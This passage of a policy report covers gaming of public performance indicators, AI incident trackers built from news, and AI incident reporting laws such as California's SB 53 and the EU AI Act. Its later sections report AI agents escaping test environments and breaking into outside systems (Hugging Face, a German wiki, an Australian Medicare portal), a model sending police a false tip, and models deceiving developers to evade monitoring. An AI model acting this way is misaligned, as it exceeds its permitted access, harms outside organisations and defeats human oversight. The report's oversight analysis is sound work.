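Research that pools many studies depends less on famous cases. Gerrish (2016), in *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations*, combined 2,188 estimates from 49 studies and found that performance management systems had a small effect on average. The effect was substantially larger in high-quality studies that recorded good management practices. George and van der Wal, in *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?*, found that performance pay had a small positive effect in public administration, which varied by outcome and country. PPIW's *Performance management and Public Service Improvement*, an evidence review for a Welsh commission, is also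 fairly positive, and adds that measures imposed across a whole field seem to work best when there are enough similar organisations to compete with and learn from each other. A regulator of only a few companies would lack that advantage.

These averages are evidence against the view that indicators usually do more harm than good. They are weaker evidence about any particular design, because well-managed organisations may both adopt good practices and perform well for other reasons. Moynihan, in *Measuring and Encouraging Performance Information Use in Government*, calls the evidence that performance systems cause better performance "remarkably thin".

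### Who measures and who checks

The best-supported feature is removing the measured party's control over the measurement. Studies in China and Gujarat used different methods, and both found large effects. But both tested several changes at once, and both concerned pollution, which is unusually easy to re-measure.

An outside measurer can still depend on those it measures, as the World Bank depended on the governments it ranked. A government designing an indicator should therefore ask who can reward or punish the measurer, as well as who does the measuring.

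An audit measure can reveal a distortion but cannot correct it. The two counts of crime in England and Wales, for example, had diverged for about a decade before the 2014 inspection. An overseer could decide in advance how large a gap between two measures will trigger an investigation, which would make a gap harder to dismiss.

Inspection can provide a similar check if inspectors start from evidence that the party being measured did not select, as the police inspectors did when they began with the public's reports. Inspection works less well if a good record leads to fewer inspections, as at Davis-Besse.

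### Meetings about the numbers

Moynihan distinguishes four ways officials use performance data. Purposeful use means finding problems and fixing them. Passive use means doing the minimum the rules require. Political use means presenting figures to look good, and perverse use means gaming them.

Three US federal reforms show how hard it is to get beyond passive use. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 made agencies set goals and report on them. From 2002 to 2008, the Bush administration also scored individual programmes. Moynihan's paper for Brookings (2016) found that managers' involvement in these two reforms had little direct effect on purposeful use but was more strongly linked to passive use. A 2010 law then required agency leaders to set priority goals and review progress every quarter.

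*Tools of Control?* (Kroll and Moynihan, 2021) compared the three reforms using four surveys of federal employees over 17 years. According to Moynihan's summary in Government Executive (*Ten Years On, How Has the Federal Performance System Performed?*, 2021), the 2010 law got managers to use data for decisions, but the earlier reforms had not. Moynihan, once a sceptic, attributes this to the quarterly reviews and shared goals, which made managers talk to each other about performance. Government Executive (2016) also reports that managers used data more where the reviews were well run.

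This evidence has two weaknesses. The surveys ask managers how much they use data, and managers may exaggerate if their bosses value it. Agencies with committed leaders may also run better meetings and use more data anyway. Even if the meetings increase the use of data, services may not improve.

*Goal-based learning and the future of performance management* (Moynihan, 2005) calls such meetings *learning forums* and argues that most reforms encourage only *single-loop learning*, which means improving an existing process. *Double-loop learning* means questioning the policy or goal itself. For nuclear plants, single-loop learning would mean looking for ways to reduce unplanned shutdowns, while double-loop learning would mean examining whether counting shutdowns still helps to identify the worst plants. *How Do Public Organizations Learn?* (Moynihan and Landuyt, 2009) found that forums that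 included dissenting views had the strongest influence on learning.

Who attends reviews also matters when several organisations share a risk, as with the close encounters between aircraft near Washington National Airport, which concerned both the FAA and the Army. GAO's *Managing for Results* (2013) found the quarterly reviews promising but told agencies to explore how to involve other relevant agencies.

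### Protected reports and public accountability

American aviation has gained many useful reports and repairs by protecting people who report their own mistakes. It is hard to say how much safer this has made flying, because there was no similar group without protection for comparison. The ambulance evidence from England and Wales suggests that services may not improve if poor performance has no consequences.

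These findings are compatible because the failures differ in who can observe them. An outsider can check the record of a late ambulance, but sometimes only the pilot knows that an instruction was misunderstood. Penalties therefore make more sense for late ambulances, while protecting pilots who report makes more sense for misunderstood instructions.

A measure intended for learning may be put to other uses. Manheim describes a British phonics test, designed to find young children at risk of reading difficulties, that officials soon used to judge teachers and schools. A promise not to punish is more credible if the body that holds the reports, such as NASA, has no power to punish.

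The public learns less about who is responsible when each organisation's incident count is not published. Publishing the counts would help, but it would also penalise honest reporting. According to Moynihan, policymakers and the public pay more attention to bad results than to good ones, so an organisation that reports more incidents could suffer even if the regulator never fines it.

A compromise, close to NASA's system, would be to publish the hazards and repairs but withhold the names of those who reported them. The public could not then compare organisations by their protected reports, but counts of voluntary reports are a poor basis for comparison anyway.

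### Moving things between categories

In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska studied a kind of gaming that an audit measure can miss. They used official documents and more than 100 interviews to examine how British departments classified their spending.

The usual statistical check for creative accounting compares the growth in a government's debt with its deficit. If debt keeps growing by more than the deficit, the government may be hiding some of its spending. Britain did well on this check, with an average gap of 0.47 per cent of GDP over 15 years. But the government was also paying for hospitals, schools and other buildings through the Private Finance Initiative, under which contractors borrowed the money and the government repaid them over 25 to 30 years. The check could not detect most of this borrowing because the official figures for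 both debt and public spending left it out. Investment under the scheme peaked at £8.6 billion in 2007–08, and up to £33 billion of liabilities was still missing from the main measure of debt in 2016–17.

The scheme also had a legitimate purpose, because it was meant to prevent the delays and cost overruns common in public building projects. Hood and Piotrowska's other two cases are similarly ambiguous. Britain moved closer to NATO's guideline of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence by counting items such as war pensions, which NATO's rules allowed. The Ministry of Defence planned to convert £1 billion a year of savings on non-cash costs, such as depreciation, into cash it could spend. The Treasury attributed 35 per cent of these savings to accounting changes contrived to show savings.

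Three chosen cases cannot establish how common such gaming is, but they show that it can involve billions of pounds even in a country with well-regarded public accounts. Hood and Piotrowska also found that new categories can create opportunities for gaming, even when the government introduces them to improve control. Each new category also makes figures harder to compare over time.

### Stable series and revised measures

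Keeping a record of each change lets people estimate its effect later, as NRC staff did for their rule on recurring problems, but they can't determine from the record alone whether the change was a good idea.

Governments may do better to change their indicator systems as little as possible. Moynihan describes a World Bank study of several countries, which found that governments often launched ambitious systems with too many measures, abandoned them in disappointment, and imposed nearly identical ones a few years later. Where systems succeeded, governments kept the same framework and adapted it. When a system is stable, staff also learn that they cannot wait for it to disappear.

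An indicator that is saturated or heavily gamed becomes less useful the longer it stays in place. A partial solution is to keep the same core questions and add new ones, as GAO's surveys of federal managers have done since 1997. When a definition has to change, an overseer can use the old and new versions together for a year. Suppose there are 80 incidents that year under the old definition and 120 under the new one, and 132 under the new one the next year. The increase is 10 per cent, from 120 to 132. Without the overlap, it would look like 65 per cent, from 80 to 132.

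Manheim recommends setting a date for re-evaluating a measure and naming events that would trigger an earlier review. A fixed date would make it harder to change a method just when a result is embarrassing. It would not stop staff from choosing the method with the most convenient results, which was one of the concerns about Chile's rank. To prevent that, staff would have to settle the new method before calculating any scores with it.

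### Secrecy and due process

Manheim discusses four ways to make a measure harder to game, each of which has a cost in fairness or accountability.

| Option | How it makes gaming harder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People cannot aim at a measure they do not know | They cannot easily challenge it, and they may work it out or learn it from a leak |
| Randomisation | Chance decides the measures or their weights, so gaming one may earn nothing | Equal performance may bring unequal rewards |
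| Diversification | Gaming one of several measures brings less benefit | People may not know which matters most, and the overseer has more measures to protect |
| Specifying the measure afterwards | The overseer can leave out measures that people have gamed | The overseer may pick a measure that justifies a decision it has already made, and feedback comes late |

Diversification is the easiest option to reconcile with due process, but it fails if people can game all the measures in the same way. Testing pupils in more subjects does not help if they cheat on every test. The other three are harder for governments to use because, as Manheim notes in an earlier version of the paper, public authorities have a greater duty to be fair than private businesses.

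Choosing measures after the fact is the design most open to abuse. Manheim suggests letting an uninvolved third party make the choice, and only by dropping or reweighting measures from a list published in advance. The World Bank's Doing Business index had neither safeguard when its managers withheld credit for Azerbaijan's reforms under an unwritten rule.

The conflict is milder if the overseer publishes the standard and keeps only the sample secret. A factory has a right to know the pollution limit and to dispute a reading, but it does not need to know which day an inspector will come. Random checks can also be effective without being very frequent. If each reading independently has a one-in-five chance of being measured again, an auditor who falsifies one reading has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a check, but an auditor who falsifies ten has only about an 11 per cent chance of avoiding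 any.

### How high the stakes should be

High stakes can both improve performance and corrupt the data, as they did in English ambulance services. Figures in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* suggest that even the weakest services improved. In the year to March 2000, two of the 17 services with comparable data reached fewer than 40 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Five years later, the worst reached 71 per cent.

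Rewarding organisations for reaching an adequate level instead of the highest possible one can lower the pressure, but the adequate level can become a new target. In Manheim's example, limits on airline crews' working hours led airlines to schedule crews as close to the limit as they could.

If the stakes of meeting a target have to be high, checks or penalties for false reporting need to increase with them. Suppose that a manager loses £100 for missing a target, and that auditors check one report in five and always recognise a false one. A manager caught falsifying loses the £100 and also pays a fine. Reporting the miss honestly costs £100, while falsifying costs, on average, one-fifth of the combined £100 and fine. A manager who cares only about money will falsify unless the fine is at least £400. If the government doubles the loss for missing the target to £200, it must also double the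 fine to £800 or have auditors check one report in three.

These figures are only illustrative, because real managers also care about honesty and reputation, and auditors miss things. But England raised the stakes for hospital managers without introducing systematic audits, which made falsification more tempting. Gujarat's accuracy bonuses made it less tempting, because auditors could earn them whether the factory was clean or dirty.

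## AI incident trackers built from news reports

The best-known counts of AI incidents come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, and the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public project that relies on volunteers. Both compile their counts mainly from news reports, so AI companies have less chance to alter the figures than English hospitals or Chinese cities had with theirs. But the counts depend on what journalists find out and choose to cover, and that can change even when the amount of harm does not.

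### How the OECD monitor works

The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD defines an *AI incident* as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

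The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that runs every day:

1. Event Registry, a news service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The monitor takes only events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, reads summaries of the rest and sorts them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
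3. The models then classify each article from its own text, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether to merge it with any of them.

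The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries, so an event that returns to the news when someone sues may be counted more than once.

For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to show any trend.

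The OECD's methodology page gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards the monitor records each day: around 10, and an average of 30. The lower figure fits *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, a 2025 article in the trade publication Anti-Corruption Report, which reported that the monitor was adding about 330 a month. The higher figure cannot be the average since the current method began in November 2024. At that rate, the monitor would have added about 16,000 entries by spring 2026, when Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 in total, including older ones. The higher figure may be a more recent rate, or a count of events before merging.

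The monitor used older machine-learning techniques before November 2024. The OECD is relabelling the earlier entries with the new method, and until it finishes, any difference between counts from before and after that date partly reflects the change in software. Even a small change in the models could matter, because only about 10 of the 1,000 events they process each day are classified as incidents or hazards. Wrongly accepting 1 per cent of the other 990 would add about 10 false entries a day and double the count.

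### Human editors and hard cases

AIID, which dates from 2020, relies on contributors to submit reports, mostly news articles, and on human editors to decide which describe an incident. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or about 40 each, and that most submitted articles they happened to read. The incident count could therefore fall because a few active contributors lost interest. The security firm RockCyber notes that a dip in 2022 came from limits on collection.

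AIID's definition of an incident includes alleged harm and near harm. For example, its editors count Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an incident. Under the OECD's definition, it would be a hazard if nobody was harmed. The two trackers' totals are therefore not comparable, even when both pick up the same events.

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe cases that are hard to count:

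- **Unclear timing.** Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm's role began or when the harm ended, and editors could record one incident or one for each family.
- **Repetition.** A popular chatbot can make the same mistake with thousands of people. AIID's editors have proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident.
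- **Harm to society.** YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the result. This may have harmed public debate without clearly harming any one viewer.
- **Missing facts.** Even the developer may not have kept the relevant records, and nobody may be able to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

The first two problems can change a count enormously. After xAI updated its chatbot Grok in December 2025, people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. TIME cites an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. If each image counted as an incident, one day at that rate would add about 100 times the 1,597 incidents that AIID held in July 2026. An editor could also reasonably record the whole episode as one incident.

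### Why the count rises

According to RockCyber, Stanford University's annual AI Index reports 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. AI systems might have become more harmful, or people might have used them more. Journalists might also have become more interested in AI incidents, or the database behind the count might have become better at finding their articles.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a longer reporting chain with six steps. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, and record it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the people who run the database must find the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States passes all six steps easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English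 may never get past the second.

Press interest can raise or lower the count. TIME attributes part of the rise to greater media scrutiny. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, agrees that attention inflates the count, but argues that journalists also stop covering individual failures as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is much stronger. If so, the count could stay flat while harm rises.

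Dividing incident counts by the amount of AI news is one way to adjust for press interest. In a conference presentation, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were increasing but remained a stable share of all AI-related news events. This is evidence that harm is not coming to dominate AI news, but it is little evidence about risk, because the share does not account for how much people use AI. Suppose AI news and incidents both double. Incidents per use will have fallen by a third if people use AI three times as much, but will have doubled if use has not changed.

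Use is a better denominator where someone has measured it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides self-driving car incidents by miles driven, using figures from California's vehicle regulator. It also adjusts for reporting delays and uses Google search interest to adjust for public attention. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), it has to rely on the popularity of open-source software for making them, which is a much weaker measure of use.

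Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from use in chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm. They estimated how many of these conversations American users had, and how often the chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
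| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the number of harmful responses rose by two-thirds while the risk per conversation nearly halved. A regulator would think chatbots were becoming more dangerous if it looked only at the total, and might miss that more people were being harmed if it looked only at the rate.

The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59 per cent probability that use rose while the risk per conversation fell, and a 32 per cent probability that the trends are too uncertain to classify. Their calculation also depends heavily on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which they apply to other companies' chatbots. OpenAI measured harmful responses on a set of difficult conversations, so the 60 and 33 per cent are probably too high for ordinary ones. Adjusting the count for use therefore means relying on data from the company being measured,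 a problem that using news reports had avoided.

### What news coverage leaves out

Another approach is to compare kinds of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and measures each theme's share of coverage over time. Some shares grew, some shrank, and some rose and fell intermittently.

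Using shares cancels out a general rise in press interest if the rise affects every theme equally. But a theme can lose share while its number of incidents grows. If privacy accounts for 20 of 100 incidents one year and 30 of 200 the next, its share falls from 20 to 15 per cent although privacy incidents have risen by half. Officials who used the shares to set priorities might cut back work on a growing problem.

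Some harms hardly appear under any theme. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) examined whether policymakers could use the two trackers to study harm to American workers. The OECD monitor had 600 entries from January 2023 to August 2024 labelled as affecting workers, but 35 per cent were about future threats. The label also covered people who built AI systems as well as people whose jobs AI was changing. Entertainment was probably over-represented because the Hollywood strikes received heavy coverage.

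AIID had no label for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for terms such as "hiring" and "workplace" and read the results. Only 57 incidents, fewer than half of the matches, were about harm to workers. All six matches for "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of 33 for "compensation" were, partly because the word also appeared in stories about consumer settlements. Ledford concludes that neither tracker is detailed or reliable enough to guide labour policy. The OECD has since changed its method, so some of the criticism of its labels may be out of date, but both trackers still depend on news reports.

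*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that news coverage favours sudden and alarming events, so a child's gradual dependence on a chatbot may never be reported. The study drew every incident from a journalist, regulator or other third party, and none from a child's own account.

### Incidents in company filings

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about important risks, so their filings are a possible check on the trackers. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested this with 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026. They could match 307 of these incidents to 21 listed companies, and searched the annual, quarterly and current reports each company filed in the 12 months after each incident.

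| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 (1.3%) |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 (1.0%) |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 (90.6%) |
| Nothing related | 22 (7.2%) |

To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents in the last two groups and found no missed disclosures. The incidents that appeared in filings mostly had large financial or legal effects. Zillow, an online property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million for its self-driving unit, Cruise.

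These results do not show that companies broke the law. Companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one bad chatbot reply makes little difference to the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues found much the same with more data in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). They used three public databases and asked the looser question of whether a company's filings had mentioned the same type of risk. Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the risk type for 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases (1.7 per cent).

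The share of incidents whose risk type was missing from company filings fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. Companies had mostly added general warnings about AI and still hardly ever described an incident, so the number of disclosed risks would have been a misleading indicator of openness. Filings also leave out nearly all the incidents in the trackers, so they cannot be used to audit the trackers.

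### A common form and open submissions

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the country, the industry and the people affected. Countries would record the same details while keeping their own laws, so that officials could compare incidents and identify high-risk systems. A common form makes descriptions more consistent, but people in some countries may still be more likely to notice or report incidents, so national totals could differ for reasons unrelated to safety.

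The OECD is also developing a process for open submissions based on the framework, and it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These sources should reveal incidents that journalists missed, but they will raise the count even if incidents become no more common, just as better recording raised the count of violent crimes in England and Wales. The OECD could avoid confusing the two effects by continuing to publish the news-based series separately. Open submissions would also let interested parties influence the count. A campaign group could submit hundreds of complaints about one company, for instance, so someone would need to check them.

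Some incidents will never reach a public tracker because only the company involved knows about them. In 2025, the non-profit MITRE opened a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on their AI systems. Like reports to NASA's similar scheme for pilots, these reports would be unsuitable for measuring how often such attacks occur.

### Uses, and the case for a survey

The trackers are most useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody had planned to measure. TIME reports that self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most common subjects in AIID before 2023, but deepfake videos have since outnumbered all three combined. More recent entries describe chatbots that appear to have reinforced users' delusions. A regulator can ask developers what they are doing about this without first knowing how common it is.

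Ranking companies by their number of incidents would be a mistake. Alphabet and Meta account for 167 of the 307 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla matched to listed companies. Both have billions of users and get heavy press coverage, so their totals may mostly reflect size and fame. A small firm that sells a faulty hiring tool to a dozen employers may never appear in a tracker.

The counts would also make poor targets. If a government penalised companies with many entries, a company could settle with victims on condition that they stayed silent, or give outside researchers less access to its systems. Both would reduce the number of news stories without making anyone safer. A government that promised to reduce the national total would be tempted to define incidents more narrowly.

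Comparing the two trackers with each other is an inadequate check on how many incidents they miss. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. If each list has 100 incidents and 50 appear on both, then each has caught half of the incidents on the other. This suggests that each catches about half of all incidents, for a true total of 200. The method works only if the lists are independent. The OECD monitor and AIID draw on many of the same news reports, so they overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate would be too low.

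A survey modelled on the crime survey could provide the independent measure by asking people whether an AI system had harmed them and whether they had told anyone. Researchers could use the answers to estimate common harms, such as scams and sexual deepfakes, without depending on the press. The answers would also help show what share of these harms reaches the trackers. The same survey could ask how much people use AI. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32 per cent of American adults had used chatbots for health information, twice as many as in 2024. Adding questions about harm to such a survey would let researchers calculate the rate of harm relative to use without relying on the companies' data.

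A survey of AI harm, like the crime survey, would miss the rarest cases, and news reports will often be the better source for those. It would also miss people who do not know AI harmed them, such as a loan applicant whom a biased model rejected.

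## Mandatory reporting of AI incidents

Some AI incidents never reach the news because only the developer knows about them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to a public authority. These laws can reveal incidents that journalists would miss, but the developer decides whether an event meets the legal definition, much as managers at Dallas–Fort Worth decided what counted as a controller's error. The laws had an early test in 2026, when AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke out of several companies' test environments and into other organisations' systems. None of these breakouts clearly met California's definition.

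### What California requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

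The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- A developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
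- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not apply in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a certain type, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is harmed, so the law covers hardly any near misses.

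A report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

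From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly report for the governor and the legislature with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders may learn little beyond the totals. The totals cover incidents that the Office has reviewed, so they could rise simply because staff looked at more of the public's reports. Separate figures for reports from developers and from the public would avoid this.

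The law also requires California's technology department to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but it requires no such review for the definition of "critical safety incident".

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will give developers 72 hours to report incidents, starting at the beginning of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that both laws use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California. Governments will learn of qualifying events sooner because of the shorter deadline, but it doesn't change which events developers must report.

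AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and defends their reliance on transparency, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument against prescribing safety measures in a statute, but it does not support a narrow definition of an incident. A government that cannot predict how models will fail especially needs reports of unexpected failures.

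Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most powerful ones, to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's draft guidance on applying this definition covers only a separate duty for "high-risk" AI systems, not Article 55, according to the law firm Freshfields.

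Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to report within two days if a model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. For other harms the limit can be up to 15 days. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that companies must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days.

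The code also mentions near misses, which the Act does not. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, explains that a near miss can require a company to reassess its safety framework, but not to report the event. European companies and regulators therefore have the beginnings of a system for learning from near misses, but the regulator may not hear about them.

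### The Hugging Face breach

During an in-house cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly.

California said that the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is unsurprising given the law's wording, because the breach killed and injured nobody, and the clause on deception would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that pointed to a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing an earlier and broader bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the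 hack*). OpenAI has already disclosed its own incident, so it has some reason to want its rivals to disclose theirs.

OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the breach. The Office judged the documents insufficient and opened an investigation. It had gained the power to enforce the AI Act only on 2 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

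Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach to the EU. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers say the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that its guidance is not binding.

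OpenAI's other dealings with the AI Office show how much discretion this uncertainty gives the company. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about its agents taking over a German wiki. Hennis doubts that the event met the legal definition, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and the wiki was dormant. But OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. If the AI Office published a count of formal reports, it would include the wiki incident but omit RubyGems, regardless of which was more dangerous.

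Much of what outsiders know about the Hugging Face breach comes from work that no law required. OpenAI published a technical report and let an outside group, METR, investigate and publish its own findings. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, says that such voluntary investigations provided concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

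The breach also prompted other developers to check their own records. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that they quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Some incidents before July had therefore gone unreported because nobody had noticed them.

### Late discovery and late disclosure

In a 2026 case, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

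In the other case, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay, but most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. If the law had covered these events, OpenAI would have missed the deadline in Australia. Anthropic would probably have met it in Philadelphia, even though the police had already had the false tip for more than two months. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a company no reason to look harder for incidents, but one that runs from the event would be unfair to a company that could not reasonably have known about it.

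Regulators could instead require each report to give the date of the incident and the date the developer discovered it, and could then publish the typical gap between them. SB 53 requires only the date of the incident. A gap that shrank over several years would be some evidence that developers were monitoring their agents better. A developer could lie about the discovery date, but its own emails and logs might later expose the lie.

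OpenAI's reason for waiting in Australia is common and partly sensible, since early findings are often wrong. The EU code deals with this by asking for a quick first report followed by updates, and SB 53 lets developers amend their reports.

### What a count of zero means

California's first annual report could list no breakouts, even though the governor's office has referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. A reader who saw only the official count might conclude that none had occurred.

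Even when events qualify for reporting, a year with no reports can be weak evidence of safety. If ten serious events happen in a year and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being reported, the chance that the government receives no reports is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

The table repeats the calculation for other reporting rates. The last column gives the smallest number of events for which the chance of receiving no reports is less than 5 per cent.

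| Chance that each event is reported | Chance of a zero count with ten events | Events needed to make a zero surprising |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 25% | 6% | 11 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 90% | Almost nil | 2 |

If developers report half of all serious events and no reports arrive, there were probably at most four events. If they report only a tenth, there could have been 28. Interpreting a count of zero therefore requires an estimate of the reporting rate.

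These figures hold only if each event has an independent chance of being reported, which is too optimistic. Similar events tend to be reported or missed together, because the same lawyers apply the same definition to all of them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a company's lawyers decide that breakouts qualify, so it reports all ten, and a 90 per cent chance that they decide otherwise, so it reports none. The company still reports a tenth of events on average, but the chance that it reports none rises from 35 to 90 per cent.

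The reporting rate can be estimated by checking how many of the events uncovered by outsiders had also been reported by developers. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own announcements. Suppose outsiders uncover 20 qualifying events in a year, and the Office of Emergency Services finds that developers had already reported eight of them. The reporting rate for that kind of event is then about 40 per cent. It is probably lower for events that outsiders cannot see, such as a model evading its monitoring inside the company.

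California will also have a rough second count of incidents, because SB 53 provides for confidential reports from certain employees of AI developers, and from 2027 the state's attorney general must summarize these reports each year. Company and employee reports will not cover exactly the same events. But if companies reported nothing in a year when their staff reported several serious problems, the state would have good reason to investigate.

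### The federal guidance

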